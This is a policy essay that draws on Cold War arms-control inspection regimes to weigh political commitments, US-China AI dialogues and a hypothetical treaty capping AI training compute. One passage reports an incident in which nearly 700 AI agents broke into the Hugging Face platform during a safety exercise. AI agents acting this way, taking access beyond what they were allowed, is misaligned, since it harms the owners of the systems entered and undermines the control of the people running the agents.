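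In 2021, when Russian troops gathered near Ukraine, Russia refused to answer a formal request for an explanation but accepted a Swiss inspection in the Voronezh and Belgorod regions, the Arms Control Association reports. In January 2022 it stopped accepting inspections and evaluation visits, citing COVID-19, and told the other states that its exercise with Belarus was below the threshold for notification. It then stayed away from every meeting they called under the Vienna Document's risk-reduction rules, according to the UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Russia must engage in credible risk management to prevent miscalculations* (2026). Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February.

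The data exchange lasted a little longer. The Czech Republic suspended its obligations toward Russia in July 2022, and Ukraine announced in November that it would stop sending data. Russia then withheld its own data for 2023, citing both decisions and the risk that Ukraine's military would use the information (TASS). According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023), Russia added that it was not renouncing the document.

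A revival is unlikely. In June 2026 the head of the OSCE, which oversees the document, proposed a plan to modernise it (Vindobona's *OSCE Security Conference in Vienna Seeks New Approaches to Arms Control* (2026)). In December Russia and Belarus said conditions were not right even to discuss updating conventional arms control, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *OSCE : la Russie et la Biélorussie dénoncent la militarisation de l'Europe* (2026).

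The Vienna Document's political form is hard to blame for Russia's refusal to admit inspectors, because Russia stopped admitting inspectors under the CFE Treaty about fourteen years earlier. The CFE Treaty was legally binding and had far more inspections. Russia suspended its participation in that treaty in 2007, according to SIPRI.

### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives

On 27 September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and warheads for short-range ground-launched missiles. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, which are intended for use in battle, from its surface ships and attack submarines. He invited the Soviet Union to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev replied eight days later with a similar list, and Boris Yeltsin extended it in January 1992. These parallel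 pledges became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

The American part involved about 2,150 ground-launched weapons, roughly 1,300 shells and 850 missile warheads. The United States had brought them home and cleared its ships by the middle of 1992, and it dismantled the last of the ground-launched weapons in 2003. Russia's foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, reported on the Russian part to a conference in 2000:

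| Type of weapon | Moscow's promise | Ivanov's report in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Artillery shells, short-range missile warheads and nuclear mines | Destroy all | Nearly finished |
| Weapons on ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft | Remove all, destroy a third | Done |
| Warheads for air-defence missiles | Destroy half | Done |
| Bombs for tactical aircraft | Destroy half | Done |

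Nobody could check this report, because neither government had promised inspections. Neither had said how many weapons it had at the start, so "half" and "a third" were fractions of an unknown number. Outside estimates of the Soviet tactical stockpile in 1991 ranged from about 12,000 warheads to almost 22,000. Russia later said it had cut the stockpile by three-quarters, which would leave about 3,000 warheads on the low estimate and 5,500 on the high one.

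Western governments and analysts now think Russia has between 1,000 and 2,000 of these weapons, so it almost certainly made deep cuts. But those estimates can't show whether it destroyed every warhead for its ground-launched missiles, as it had promised. In 2004 a senior American official, Stephen Rademaker, voiced concern that it had not. Russia's foreign ministry objected that the measures had been voluntary, so Russia had no obligations. An inspection might have settled whether the warheads had been destroyed, but the two countries had no agreement allowing one.

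The pledges were also easy to reverse. In late 2023 the US Congress passed a law requiring the Pentagon to develop a new nuclear cruise missile for attack submarines, which would bring back the kind of weapon Bush had removed. The United States does not have to withdraw from a treaty before deploying it.

### How much time political form saves

Political commitments shorten the wait after states reach an agreement. The CFE Treaty, which many of the same countries negotiated a few years after Stockholm, is a useful comparison.

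| | Negotiation | Wait before taking effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm Document | 32 months | 3 months | 35 months |
| CFE Treaty | 20 months | 24 months | 44 months |

The Stockholm talks were the slower of the two, so the political form of the agreement did not speed up the negotiations. Negotiators spent the first eighteen months mostly arguing about whether to adopt general declarations or concrete measures, according to the history in the U.S. State Department's *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures*. For an AI agreement, a political commitment could avoid the median 22-month ratification delay, but not the months or years of talks before it.

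The nuclear initiatives were much quicker because Bush skipped the talks as well. START I was signed two months before his speech, but the United States had cleared its ships of tactical nuclear weapons more than two years before that treaty entered into force. Bush could skip talks only because he was willing to act without knowing what Moscow would do. After German reunification the short-range weapons had few plausible targets, and American officials worried about who would control the Soviet ones if the Soviet Union fell apart. A president who thought a larger training run would give the country a decisive advantage would be much less willing to hold back first.

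A political commitment should also be easier to update than a treaty because changes don't need ratification, but the governments still have to agree on them. Since 2010 the participating states have been able to amend the Vienna Document by a decision that takes effect immediately. They are supposed to reissue it every five years, but they have not done so since 2011. Before 2014 Russia wanted to modernise it and NATO countries were not interested. Later NATO countries wanted to modernise it and Russia was not interested.

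### What inspection added

The argument that inspection makes a political promise credible rests mainly on cases like Minsk. The United States had a specific doubt about troop numbers, and four officers resolved it in two days. Under the nuclear initiatives, a doubt about warheads has lasted for decades.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of inspection, because a military exercise is much easier to check than a stockpile. A helicopter crew can see fifteen thousand soldiers in open country, but a warhead can be hidden in a small bunker. The Stockholm Document also required less of states. They had to announce exercises but did not have to give up any tanks, so they had little reason to cheat.

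Inspection also depends on the host's continued cooperation. The Soviet Union accepted it only in August 1986, after Gorbachev had come to power and met Reagan in Geneva, and the State Department's history credits that change with making a substantial agreement possible. The next year Moscow was negotiating the INF Treaty and had strong reason to show that it would treat inspectors well. In 2022 the same three-inspection quota and ban on refusal still applied, but Russia was preparing an invasion and had strong reason to keep inspectors out.

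Even so, when a government that has accepted inspectors for thirty years suddenly refuses them, the other governments have a warning. That warning is less useful than a working inspection, but an agreement without inspection can't provide it.

Inspection does not guarantee that a political commitment will last. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which was a political commitment, even though international inspectors had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was complying.

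### Notice and visits for AI training

The United States and China could make a similar agreement about AI, in which each gives notice of large training runs, admits observers to the largest and accepts a few visits a year. This would go further than the AI declarations governments have made so far, which do not provide for inspectors. Zagorski (2024) notes that transparency measures can stand alone, as in the Vienna Document, or form part of a binding treaty, as in the CFE Treaty. Transparency measures for AI could start alone and later become the monitoring chapter of a treaty.

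In *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Miotto (2025) doubts that states will let rivals inspect their military AI software, partly because inspection would reveal weaknesses and partly because nobody is sure how to test the software. He expects measures on hardware to be more practical. The same reasoning favours visits that count chips and check power records over visits that examine code.

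**Notice.** Suppose each government promised to give 42 days' notice of any training run above 10<sup>25</sup> operations and to state its size, place and dates. The developer would have to decide on the run six weeks ahead, which is inconvenient but probably manageable for a project that costs many millions of dollars. The text should define all training for one model as one run, wherever it happens. Otherwise a developer could split a run into pieces below the threshold, as critics accused Russia of doing with its exercises. The text should also omit Stockholm's exception for unannounced exercises, because a developer could call almost any run a last-minute decision.

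Observers could attend training runs above a higher threshold, say 10<sup>26</sup> operations. They would confirm the number of chips, watch the run start and compare the electricity used with the run's announced size. They would not need to see the training data or the finished model.

Visits need a different quota from the one in the Stockholm rules, under which no country could inspect the same state more than once a year. That limit made sense among 35 countries but would give the United States and China only one visit each a year. If China had 60 large data centres and the United States chose three at random, a particular site would have a one in 20 chance of a visit. But the Minsk inspectors did not choose at random. If chip sales and satellite images narrowed the suspicious sites to six, three visits would give each a one in two chance.

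The 36-hour deadline would be too slow for some runs. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips performs 10<sup>25</sup> operations in a little over a day, so inspectors might arrive after the run had finished. The same cluster needs about 12 days for 10<sup>26</sup>, which leaves time for inspectors to arrive before the run ends. For shorter runs, the agreement would have to require developers to keep logs that inspectors could examine later.

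The Stockholm exemption for sensitive sites would also need rewriting for AI. An army can keep visitors out of its command posts and still show them an exercise in a field. With AI, the sensitive site is the one inspectors need to enter, so the exemption should cover specific items such as code and stored models rather than whole buildings.

### Who has to agree at home

In 1986, governments could promise to open their military exercises to inspection because they commanded the armies. But companies own most of the data centres that matter for AI, so an American president could promise access to them only with a new law or the owners' consent.

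| Measure | For the US government's own sites | For American companies' sites |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of a large run | Presidential order | Companies' consent, or a reporting law |
| Yearly calendar of planned runs | Presidential order | Consent or a law, with protection for trade secrets |
| Observers | Presidential order, except where secrecy laws apply | Consent or a law |
| Short-notice visits with no refusal | Presidential order, except where secrecy laws apply | Consent given in advance, or a law that provides for warrants |

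Inspection by consent could be practical, because only a few companies have clusters large enough to matter. The president could ask each of them to sign a contract accepting up to three visits a year at 36 hours' notice. The contract should give consent for the whole year, because a company that could decide on each visit separately would in effect have the right of refusal that the Stockholm Document abolished. The government could also make such a contract a condition of selling AI to federal agencies. It could not easily force a company that did no government business to sign, and the companies that had signed would complain that they had to admit foreign engineers while their rival did not.

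Chinese ministries could probably order their companies to cooperate, which would create an imbalance if American companies could still refuse. The two governments could address this by listing the covered sites in an annex and adding a Chinese site each time an American company signed.

An agreement like this would not limit the size of any training run. Stockholm's rule on exercises of more than 40,000 troops came closer to a limit, because it banned them unless a state had listed them in its calendar by the previous 15 November. The AI equivalent would ban runs above, say, 10<sup>27</sup> operations unless the government had listed them by the same date. A company that decided on such a run in January would have to wait until the following year, and its rivals and their governments would know about the run at least six weeks before it started. Enforcing this rule against an unwilling American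 company would require an act of Congress.

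## Political commitments on AI made so far

Since 2023 governments have made several political commitments on AI, and a few of them restrict how a state may use it. None of them limits how large a model anyone may train, and no AI agreement yet has notice periods or inspections like those in the Stockholm Document.

These commitments also can't cover a ratification lag, because no government has signed a treaty limiting frontier AI. The Council of Europe's convention is awaiting ratifications, but it has no cap for states to observe early. A government could keep every promise in the table without knowing what a future cap would require.

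| Commitment | Who made it | Conduct it limits | Who checks | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | None | Nobody | No end date |
| Seoul Declaration, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | None | Nobody | No end date |
| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | 16 companies at first | Building or releasing models above each company's own risk threshold | Mainly the company | No end date |
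| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | US, China | Letting AI decide to use nuclear weapons | Nobody | No end date |
| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | US, China | None | Nobody | No end date |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | US, China | Major military action with no human involved | Nobody | No published terms |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six US companies and President Trump | Running a company without the agreed internal controls | An outside auditor | Companies can leave without breaking a law |

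### Bletchley, Seoul and Paris

The British government held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the EU recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to study the risks together and to meet again. Getting both the United States and China to endorse the declaration was an achievement, but it did not limit the size of the models their companies could train.

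At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted a similar declaration. The next day, ministers from a larger group issued a statement saying they would work out the thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe without safeguards. They wanted proposals in time for the following summit, in France. China joined neither the declaration nor the statement.

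That was the closest governments came to agreeing on a shared limit. The statement from the Paris summit in February 2025 set no such thresholds. China signed it, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The first summit's declaration, which required the least of the two countries, is the only one of the three summits' main declarations that both the United States and China endorsed.

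Companies promised more than governments did. In Seoul, 16 of them, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, pledged to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. No government has accepted such a conditional limit on training in any of these texts. Each company, however, chooses its own threshold and largely decides for itself whether a model has crossed it.

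Campaigners have asked governments for firmer limits. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do. No such agreement is in sight. The "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", launched around the UN General Assembly, is also an appeal. Appeals can help build support for a treaty, but they don't restrain developers in the meantime.

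### Human control of weapons

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* called the statement the first of its kind between the two countries. Both governments put the commitment in writing, China in its official summary of the meeting.

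The two leaders probably gave up little by agreeing that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, since neither had shown any wish to hand that decision to a machine. Compliance would also be very hard to check, because an inspector would need to see how a nuclear command system works.

The Shenzhen meeting of 19 November 2026 seems to have extended the idea to other weapons, although the scope of the understanding is unclear. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it in two ways in the same interview, quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human. If a general ordered an attack and a drone then chose its own target, that would break the first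 version but probably not the second.

Xi's own remarks were more general. He said the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how the military pledge would work, according to the headline of Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The Lima statement was narrower but is the better commitment, because each government can quote the other's written account of it.

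### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Under Trump, the subject moved into their trade negotiations. During economic and trade consultations in September 2026, officials had exchanges on AI that China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called candid and constructive. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the two teams, according to United Daily News's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

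Trump and Xi formalized these talks at their Washington summit a few days later. The official American account is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its main terms. The two countries set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, to "exchange views on risks and benefits". They would meet again by November, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

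Exchanging views doesn't oblige either country to train less. Trump told reporters the same weekend that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more and gave it as his reason for not opening up to China, so he will be reluctant to admit Chinese inspectors.

Trump's tone changed a little in November. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, he announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" because the technology "may be too super". This is the first hint that the two leaders might negotiate limits, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. In the same appearance, Trump promised to keep pushing for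 new data centres in the United States.

AI was also only one of several subjects in Shenzhen. The leaders met for about an hour, and their agenda included trade, Iran and Taiwan, according to Global Times and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump and Xi also issued a separate declaration with Vladimir Putin on UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear risks. The Greek newspaper Ta Nea did not list AI among the conclusions. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*.

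The American measure that most directly limits Chinese training is an export control, which China never agreed to. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in other countries three days before the meeting. China objected. Export controls can slow a rival while a treaty awaits ratification, but they can't replace a cap on both sides because they don't limit training by American companies. They may also make China less willing to disclose what chips it has.

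### Is the incident channel working?

There is no public evidence that the US-China channel for urgent AI warnings is operating. After the September summit, Bessent was still describing a notification process that he planned to propose, according to The News International's *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China*. In a speech on 10 November, he said both governments had agreed to set up a direct line for urgent warnings, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. VOA noted that his remarks did not make clear whether anyone could use the line yet. A week later, public statements still did not identify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

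United Daily News reported that the next round of the dialogue would take place on 27 November. No result appears to have been published, but the channel could still exist, since governments don't always announce that a hotline works.

The harder problem is deciding which incidents to report. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found this unclear, and the experts VOA interviewed had different incidents in mind. Paul Triolo suggested an alert whenever an autonomous AI agent gets into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

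These thresholds would have led to different outcomes in July 2026, when nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. Triolo's would have required the United States to tell China, while Chan's probably would not have, since no hospital or power station stopped working.

Each government also has a reason to keep quiet, because by sending an alert it would reveal to its rival that one of its companies has lost control of a model, and perhaps what the model can do. Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how the two sides protect such information.

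Even a perfect incident channel would carry news only of things that had already gone wrong, so China would not learn from it that an American company was about to start a huge training run. If the two countries ever agreed to exchange notices of such plans, they could use the same officials and secure line, which would save some time.

### What companies promised the White House

Companies do most AI training, so their promises to their own government also matter. These promises are not commitments between states, and China has no right to demand that the companies keep them. But they provide the only systematic evidence on whether developers keep voluntary promises about AI.

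In July 2023 seven companies made eight commitments to the Biden White House, including to test models before release, protect them from theft and report publicly on what they can do. Nine more companies joined over the following year. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues, so the commitments were explicitly an interim arrangement, though one pending a law rather than a treaty.

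*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, August 2025) scored all 16 companies against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments, giving credit for conduct they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83%. The scores do not appear to have been updated since, so they do not cover the models of 2026.

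The 53% is based on public information, without any inspections, so it is not quite a rate of compliance, though people often quote it as one. A company that did everything it promised but published nothing would score zero, and a company could score well by describing safeguards that work badly.

The average score for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, was 17%. Of the 16 companies, 11 scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54%. Some of the 11 may protect their models well but withhold the details to avoid helping thieves. Outsiders, including rival governments, can't distinguish these companies from ones that do nothing. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet their commitments in a form that others can verify.

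Trump and six companies signed an accord on AI development on 29 September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. He called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and not enforceable in court, as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

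Having an outside auditor is better than relying on a company's word. But the auditor would check whether the company follows its own controls, which need not include a limit on training. The Chinese government would also have little reason to trust an auditor it had no part in choosing.

### First steps or substitutes?

Supporters of the dialogue see it as a first step. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation, and Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks talks could build confidence and help each government understand the risks. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking" before a crisis comes. In September, Xinhua quoted China's Foreign Ministry as saying it was willing to continue the dialogue, although the ministry wants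 the United Nations at the centre of AI governance.

There is some evidence from the Cold War that weak political commitments can grow into stronger ones. The weak Helsinki rules of 1975 led to the Stockholm inspections of 1986, but that took eleven years and a new Soviet leader who wanted better relations.

The opposite view is that the dialogue is a substitute for limits. A president can point to it when voters ask what he is doing about AI, and companies can keep training larger models while officials discuss how to describe an accident. McGuire himself thought the September summit's limited results might be close to the most the relationship would allow. If he is right, the dialogue is not leading to a cap, and governments that treat it as progress toward one will waste time.

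The record since 2023 fits this second view somewhat better. In Seoul, governments promised to work on risk thresholds, but they dropped them in Paris. The US-China pledges have expanded from nuclear weapons to other military action, but the newer pledge is vaguer and neither country can verify the other's compliance. Still, two months is too short to judge the dialogue, which gives officials their only regular occasion to propose anything stricter.

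Bessent expected the United States and China to compare how they test advanced models before release. Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin in November, wanted them to discuss next what developers must do before releasing a system. A shared duty to test would not cap training, but it would be the first commitment between the two countries to require anything of developers before an accident happens.

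## A worked timetable for an agreement capping AI training

The hypothetical timetable below shows how several of the arrangements described so far could work together if governments agreed to limit AI training. No state has proposed it, and the dates are assumptions.

Suppose the United States, China and ten other countries sign a treaty that forbids training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The cap falls by a factor of three each year from signature, to offset average improvements in training methods. The treaty takes 30 months to enter into force, longer than the historical median of 22 months. Its baseline date is three months before signature, so once the treaty is in force, nobody may keep a model that was trained after the baseline date and exceeds the cap.

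The signatories agree on three more things the same day:

- The United States and China will apply parts of the treaty provisionally. Duties that their executives can carry out alone start at signature. The cap on companies starts on the first day of the month after both governments report that their domestic rules are ready. Either can leave with 60 days' notice, and other signatories may opt in.
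- A preparatory commission will start work on a chip register and inspection methods.
- Washington and Beijing make a political commitment to keep their own governments' training runs below the cap, and to accept three short-notice visits a year to a list of sites.

The promise about government runs is political because a binding limit on military AI might need a vote in Congress.

### From signature to month 30

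On **signature day**, all twelve signatories take on the narrow Article 18 duty, which probably bars them from destroying training records that inspectors will need later. The United States and China must also give notice of government training runs above a tenth of the cap. Companies have no new duties, so one could lawfully begin a run a hundred times larger than the cap, although it would have to delete the resulting model in 30 months. Inspections have not started, but the United States and China watch each other by satellite, and each deposits a digital fingerprint of its full list of sites and chips.

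By **day 30**, the United States and China must declare every government cluster more powerful than 10,000 H100 chips. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find data centres about that size, so a government that left one off the list would risk exposure. The commission has members but hardly any staff, and each side has to check the other's declaration itself. A state may still lawfully build new data centres and let its companies train whatever they like. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could, since signature, have performed about 250 times the capped number of operations.

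At **month 6**, the commission's staff start comparing chip sales with declarations. Smuggling soon complicates the comparison. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The gap between those figures would fill nine clusters of 100,000 chips, so the first register could not rule out a hidden cluster. Inspectors also make their first visits, to government supercomputers and to companies that have agreed by contract to admit them. They can count chips and read power records. A company that has not signed a contract can turn them away without its government breaking a promise.

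At **month 12**, Congress passes a law capping companies' training runs, and Chinese ministries issue a matching order. This is the most optimistic assumption in the timetable, since the 1972 joint resolution on missile launchers took Congress 122 days and regulated no companies. Both governments report that they are ready, and the next month the cap on companies becomes a binding international duty, about a year and a half before the treaty enters into force. A company that exceeds the cap then breaks domestic law, and its government breaks international law if it allows this.

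The cap may already be too late. Scher and colleagues argue that governments need to stop training before anyone has built a dangerous model. After that, governments would also have to control how people run the model, which requires much more intrusive checks.

The ten other signatories matter more from this point. Scher and colleagues expect that if only the United States and China held back, the next closest country would catch up in a couple of years, less than the whole wait. Any of the ten that has not opted in can lawfully let its companies exceed the cap until the treaty binds it.

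At **month 30**, the treaty enters into force for the states that have ratified it, and a permanent organisation replaces the commission. If the treaty's other rules follow the draft by Scher and colleagues, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve, in writing and at the site, any run between 10<sup>22</sup> operations and the cap. Either country could therefore block the other's permitted research, and a senator might have delayed ratification over this. Under the same rules, states may still run older models and train small ones without approval. They may also leave with 12 months' notice, but a departing state must first hand over or disable its large chip clusters.

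### The arrangements compared

The table compares the arrangements as they would apply to a training cap, including two that the hypothetical doesn't use in full. One is an interim agreement, which adds little when the full treaty is finished. The other is a general promise to observe the whole treaty, which would cover companies in the United States that neither the president nor a ministry could yet control.

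| Arrangement | Speed | Legal force | Power to check | Notice needed to leave | New domestic law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 18 duty | At signature | Binding but narrow | None | None, once the state makes clear it will not join | No |
| Provisional application | At signature, or a later agreed date | Binding, for the parts applied | Only what those parts allow | None by default, 60 days here | Yes, to cap American companies |
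| Preparatory commission | Exists at signature, staff in about six months | Members owe duties to the commission only | Records and volunteers' sites | Depends on its founding resolution | Not for voluntary work |
| Interim agreement | About four months in 1972 | Binding until it expires | Whatever the parties agree | Six months in 1972 | Yes, to cap American companies |
| Observance without ratification | When leaders announce it | None | Satellites and other remote tools | None | Yes, unless companies consent |
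| Political commitment with visits | About three months in 1986 | None | Short-notice visits to covered sites | None | Yes, unless companies consent |
| Treaty in force | Month 30 here | Fully binding | Inspectors | 12 months in the draft by Scher and colleagues | Yes |

The need for domestic legislation delays almost every arrangement that would restrict American companies. A government that wants a cap quickly should therefore start drafting that legislation during the negotiations.

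### A new president rejects the treaty

If a new American president who opposes the treaty takes office in month 18, the political commitments fail first. The president can order a government laboratory to exceed the cap without breaking any international obligation, and perhaps without anyone abroad finding out. The president can then end the Article 18 duty by sending a letter to the depositary, effective the day it arrives.

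The provisional duties, including the cap on companies, last another 60 days. Even the four months' notice that Finke recommends is shorter than usual, at the 28th percentile in a study of 86 international agreements. China would probably give notice too, since it would have little reason to limit only its own companies.

The American law lasts longest because only Congress can repeal it, but China would have to decide whether to rely on a law the president might not enforce. If the treaty required American ratification and never received it, the treaty could not enter into force, but the commission might carry on for decades, as the one for the nuclear test ban has.

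Leaving would be harder if the United States and China could permanently shut off each other's chip clusters. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would allow this but leave them out of their draft. They cite a 2024 estimate, by Onni Aarne and others, that secure controls on chips would take two to five years to develop. If engineers started on signature day, a 30-month wait might be just long enough. The switches could be limited to commercial data centres, since it is hard to imagine either country's military accepting a switch in its rival's hands.

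### A government suspects a hidden training run

Now suppose the treaty survives, but in month 15 one government's satellites find a smelter in the other's territory that uses a huge amount of electricity and ships almost no aluminium. The visits fail first, because they cover only listed sites, so the host government can keep inspectors out of the smelter without breaking its promise.

The commission can check whether the sales records leave enough chips unaccounted for to fill such a building, but it can't go inside. Although the cap on companies is binding by now, the suspicious government can't prove a breach. If it responds by letting its own companies exceed the cap, it may commit the first provable breach. It would be safer to give 60 days' notice and leave the agreement. The cap could then collapse because of a suspicion that one inspection might have resolved.

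Waiting for the treaty to enter into force might not help. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a government has five days to answer a complaint and must open a suspected site within 24 hours of a decision to inspect. But the Executive Council must approve inspections by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the procedure is modelled, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council's members vote to stop it. This rule is better because a suspected state could not block an inspection by itself, even on a council of two. Negotiators could also apply the rule provisionally, though inspectors would need a law authorizing warrants before they could enter an American company without its consent.

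Even a prompt inspection might miss the run, because a cluster of 100,000 H100s can finish about eight runs at the original cap in 24 hours. Inspectors would be looking more for undeclared chips and missing logs than for a run in progress.

People who work at the site are another source of information. The draft would require states to protect anyone who reports hidden chips or forbidden training, and to offer them asylum. Either government could make that offer from the day of signature without the other's agreement. It would work best in a country whose engineers can travel, but the other government might see it as an invitation to defect.

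### A new method makes the cap too loose

In the third case, researchers publish a training method in month 20 that cuts the compute needed for a given model about sevenfold, as the transformer did. The cap's yearly reduction is too small to offset that. The provisionally applied cap fails first, because companies can now lawfully train models that the negotiators meant to forbid.

The United States and China could agree on a lower cap within days, but if Congress had written the old cap into the statute, American companies could keep using it until Congress voted again. The law should therefore let an agency change the cap. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, point out that the EU's AI Act, President Biden's 2023 order and a vetoed California bill all gave an official body the job of revising their compute thresholds. They also cite a suggestion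 by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler that revisions might be necessary every couple of months, which would be too often for any legislature.

Monitoring also becomes harder, because after a sevenfold gain about 1,400 chips could do what 10,000 did before. Scher and colleagues consider clusters of 10,000 chips fairly easy to find but are unsure about clusters of 1,000, so satellites that were good enough in month 19 might not be in month 21. The commission's register would be less affected, because it counts chips wherever they are.

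A signatory might also use the discovery as a reason to leave. Finke discusses Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, which lets a state end a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances in a few narrow cases. He thinks one likely case is a country outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance to build more advanced AI than its members. A more efficient training method could give it that chance. But Article 62 requires a change that the parties did not foresee, and parties that wrote a yearly reduction into their cap could hardly claim that they did not foresee efficiency gains. In the hypothetical, a state that wanted to leave in month 20 would find it simpler to give its 60 days' notice.

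### The staged path

Scher and colleagues have published the most detailed route to a cap. They describe it as a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation, and it has six stages:

1. The United States and China issue a joint declaration, in which they promise not to be the first to attack critical infrastructure with AI-driven cyberattacks. They start tracking chips.
2. They set up secure channels between officials, exchange confidential reports each year on their most important systems, and give notice of major training runs.
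3. They negotiate the cap and the other limits, and test ways to verify what chips are doing.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Governments use the time to work on making superintelligence safe, and on problems such as unemployment and the concentration of power.
6. The world puts the solutions into practice and develops superintelligence safely.

The notices and reports in the second stage resemble those in the hypothetical timetable, but they come before the treaty is signed instead of after. That order is probably better, because if inspectors and officials had two years of practice before anyone signed, the commission would not spend its first six months hiring people and arguing about how to count operations.

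The six stages have no dates, and the scenario goes from negotiation to implementation without a ratification stage. The draft agreement's 15 articles also have no rule for entry into force or provisional application.

Scher and colleagues expect governments to prepare before entry into force. Authorities would track large clusters, train staff and prepare buildings for chips that have to be moved, while companies could install security equipment early. But none of these steps would limit training, and the draft does not require them. Scher and colleagues present the text as an illustration for negotiators to revise, so they have not ruled out early limits by omitting them. Negotiators could add the missing provisions in two short articles, one on entry into force and one listing the duties that start at signature.

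### A conditional treaty

Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty whose compute threshold would determine which models are examined closely, rather than cap the size of training runs. AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that test advanced models, would examine each model above the threshold at intervals during development. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, the state would have to make the developer pause. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and management, and cloud companies would report how much compute their customers used.

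They don't choose a number for the threshold. The proposals they reviewed range from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a ten-thousandfold difference, so agreeing on a number could take up much of the negotiations.

This design would handle a new training method better than a fixed cap would, because institutes would judge what a model can do and could lower the threshold themselves. A state could also start much of the work before ratification, since some institutes already test models and a government can require its own cloud companies to file reports.

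It would work less well if a government suspected a hidden training run, because an institute can't examine a model it doesn't know about. It also depends on tests that are not yet reliable enough. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's institute as warning that evaluations can't currently certify a system as safe. And an institute may get full access only to models developed in its own country, so the United States and China would each have to trust the other's institute to judge its own country's models. They would probably find it easier to trust a count of chips.

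### Are treaties too slow?

Some researchers would not wait for a treaty of either kind. Scholefield and colleagues attribute this view to 2024 work by Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, and by Huw Roberts and others. These researchers think rivalry between states and slow negotiation and ratification make a new agreement or institution unrealistic in the near future. They would strengthen existing institutions, including the UN, the G7, standards bodies and the safety institutes. Klein and Patrick expect non-binding declarations and shared norms first, which might lead to binding agreements later.

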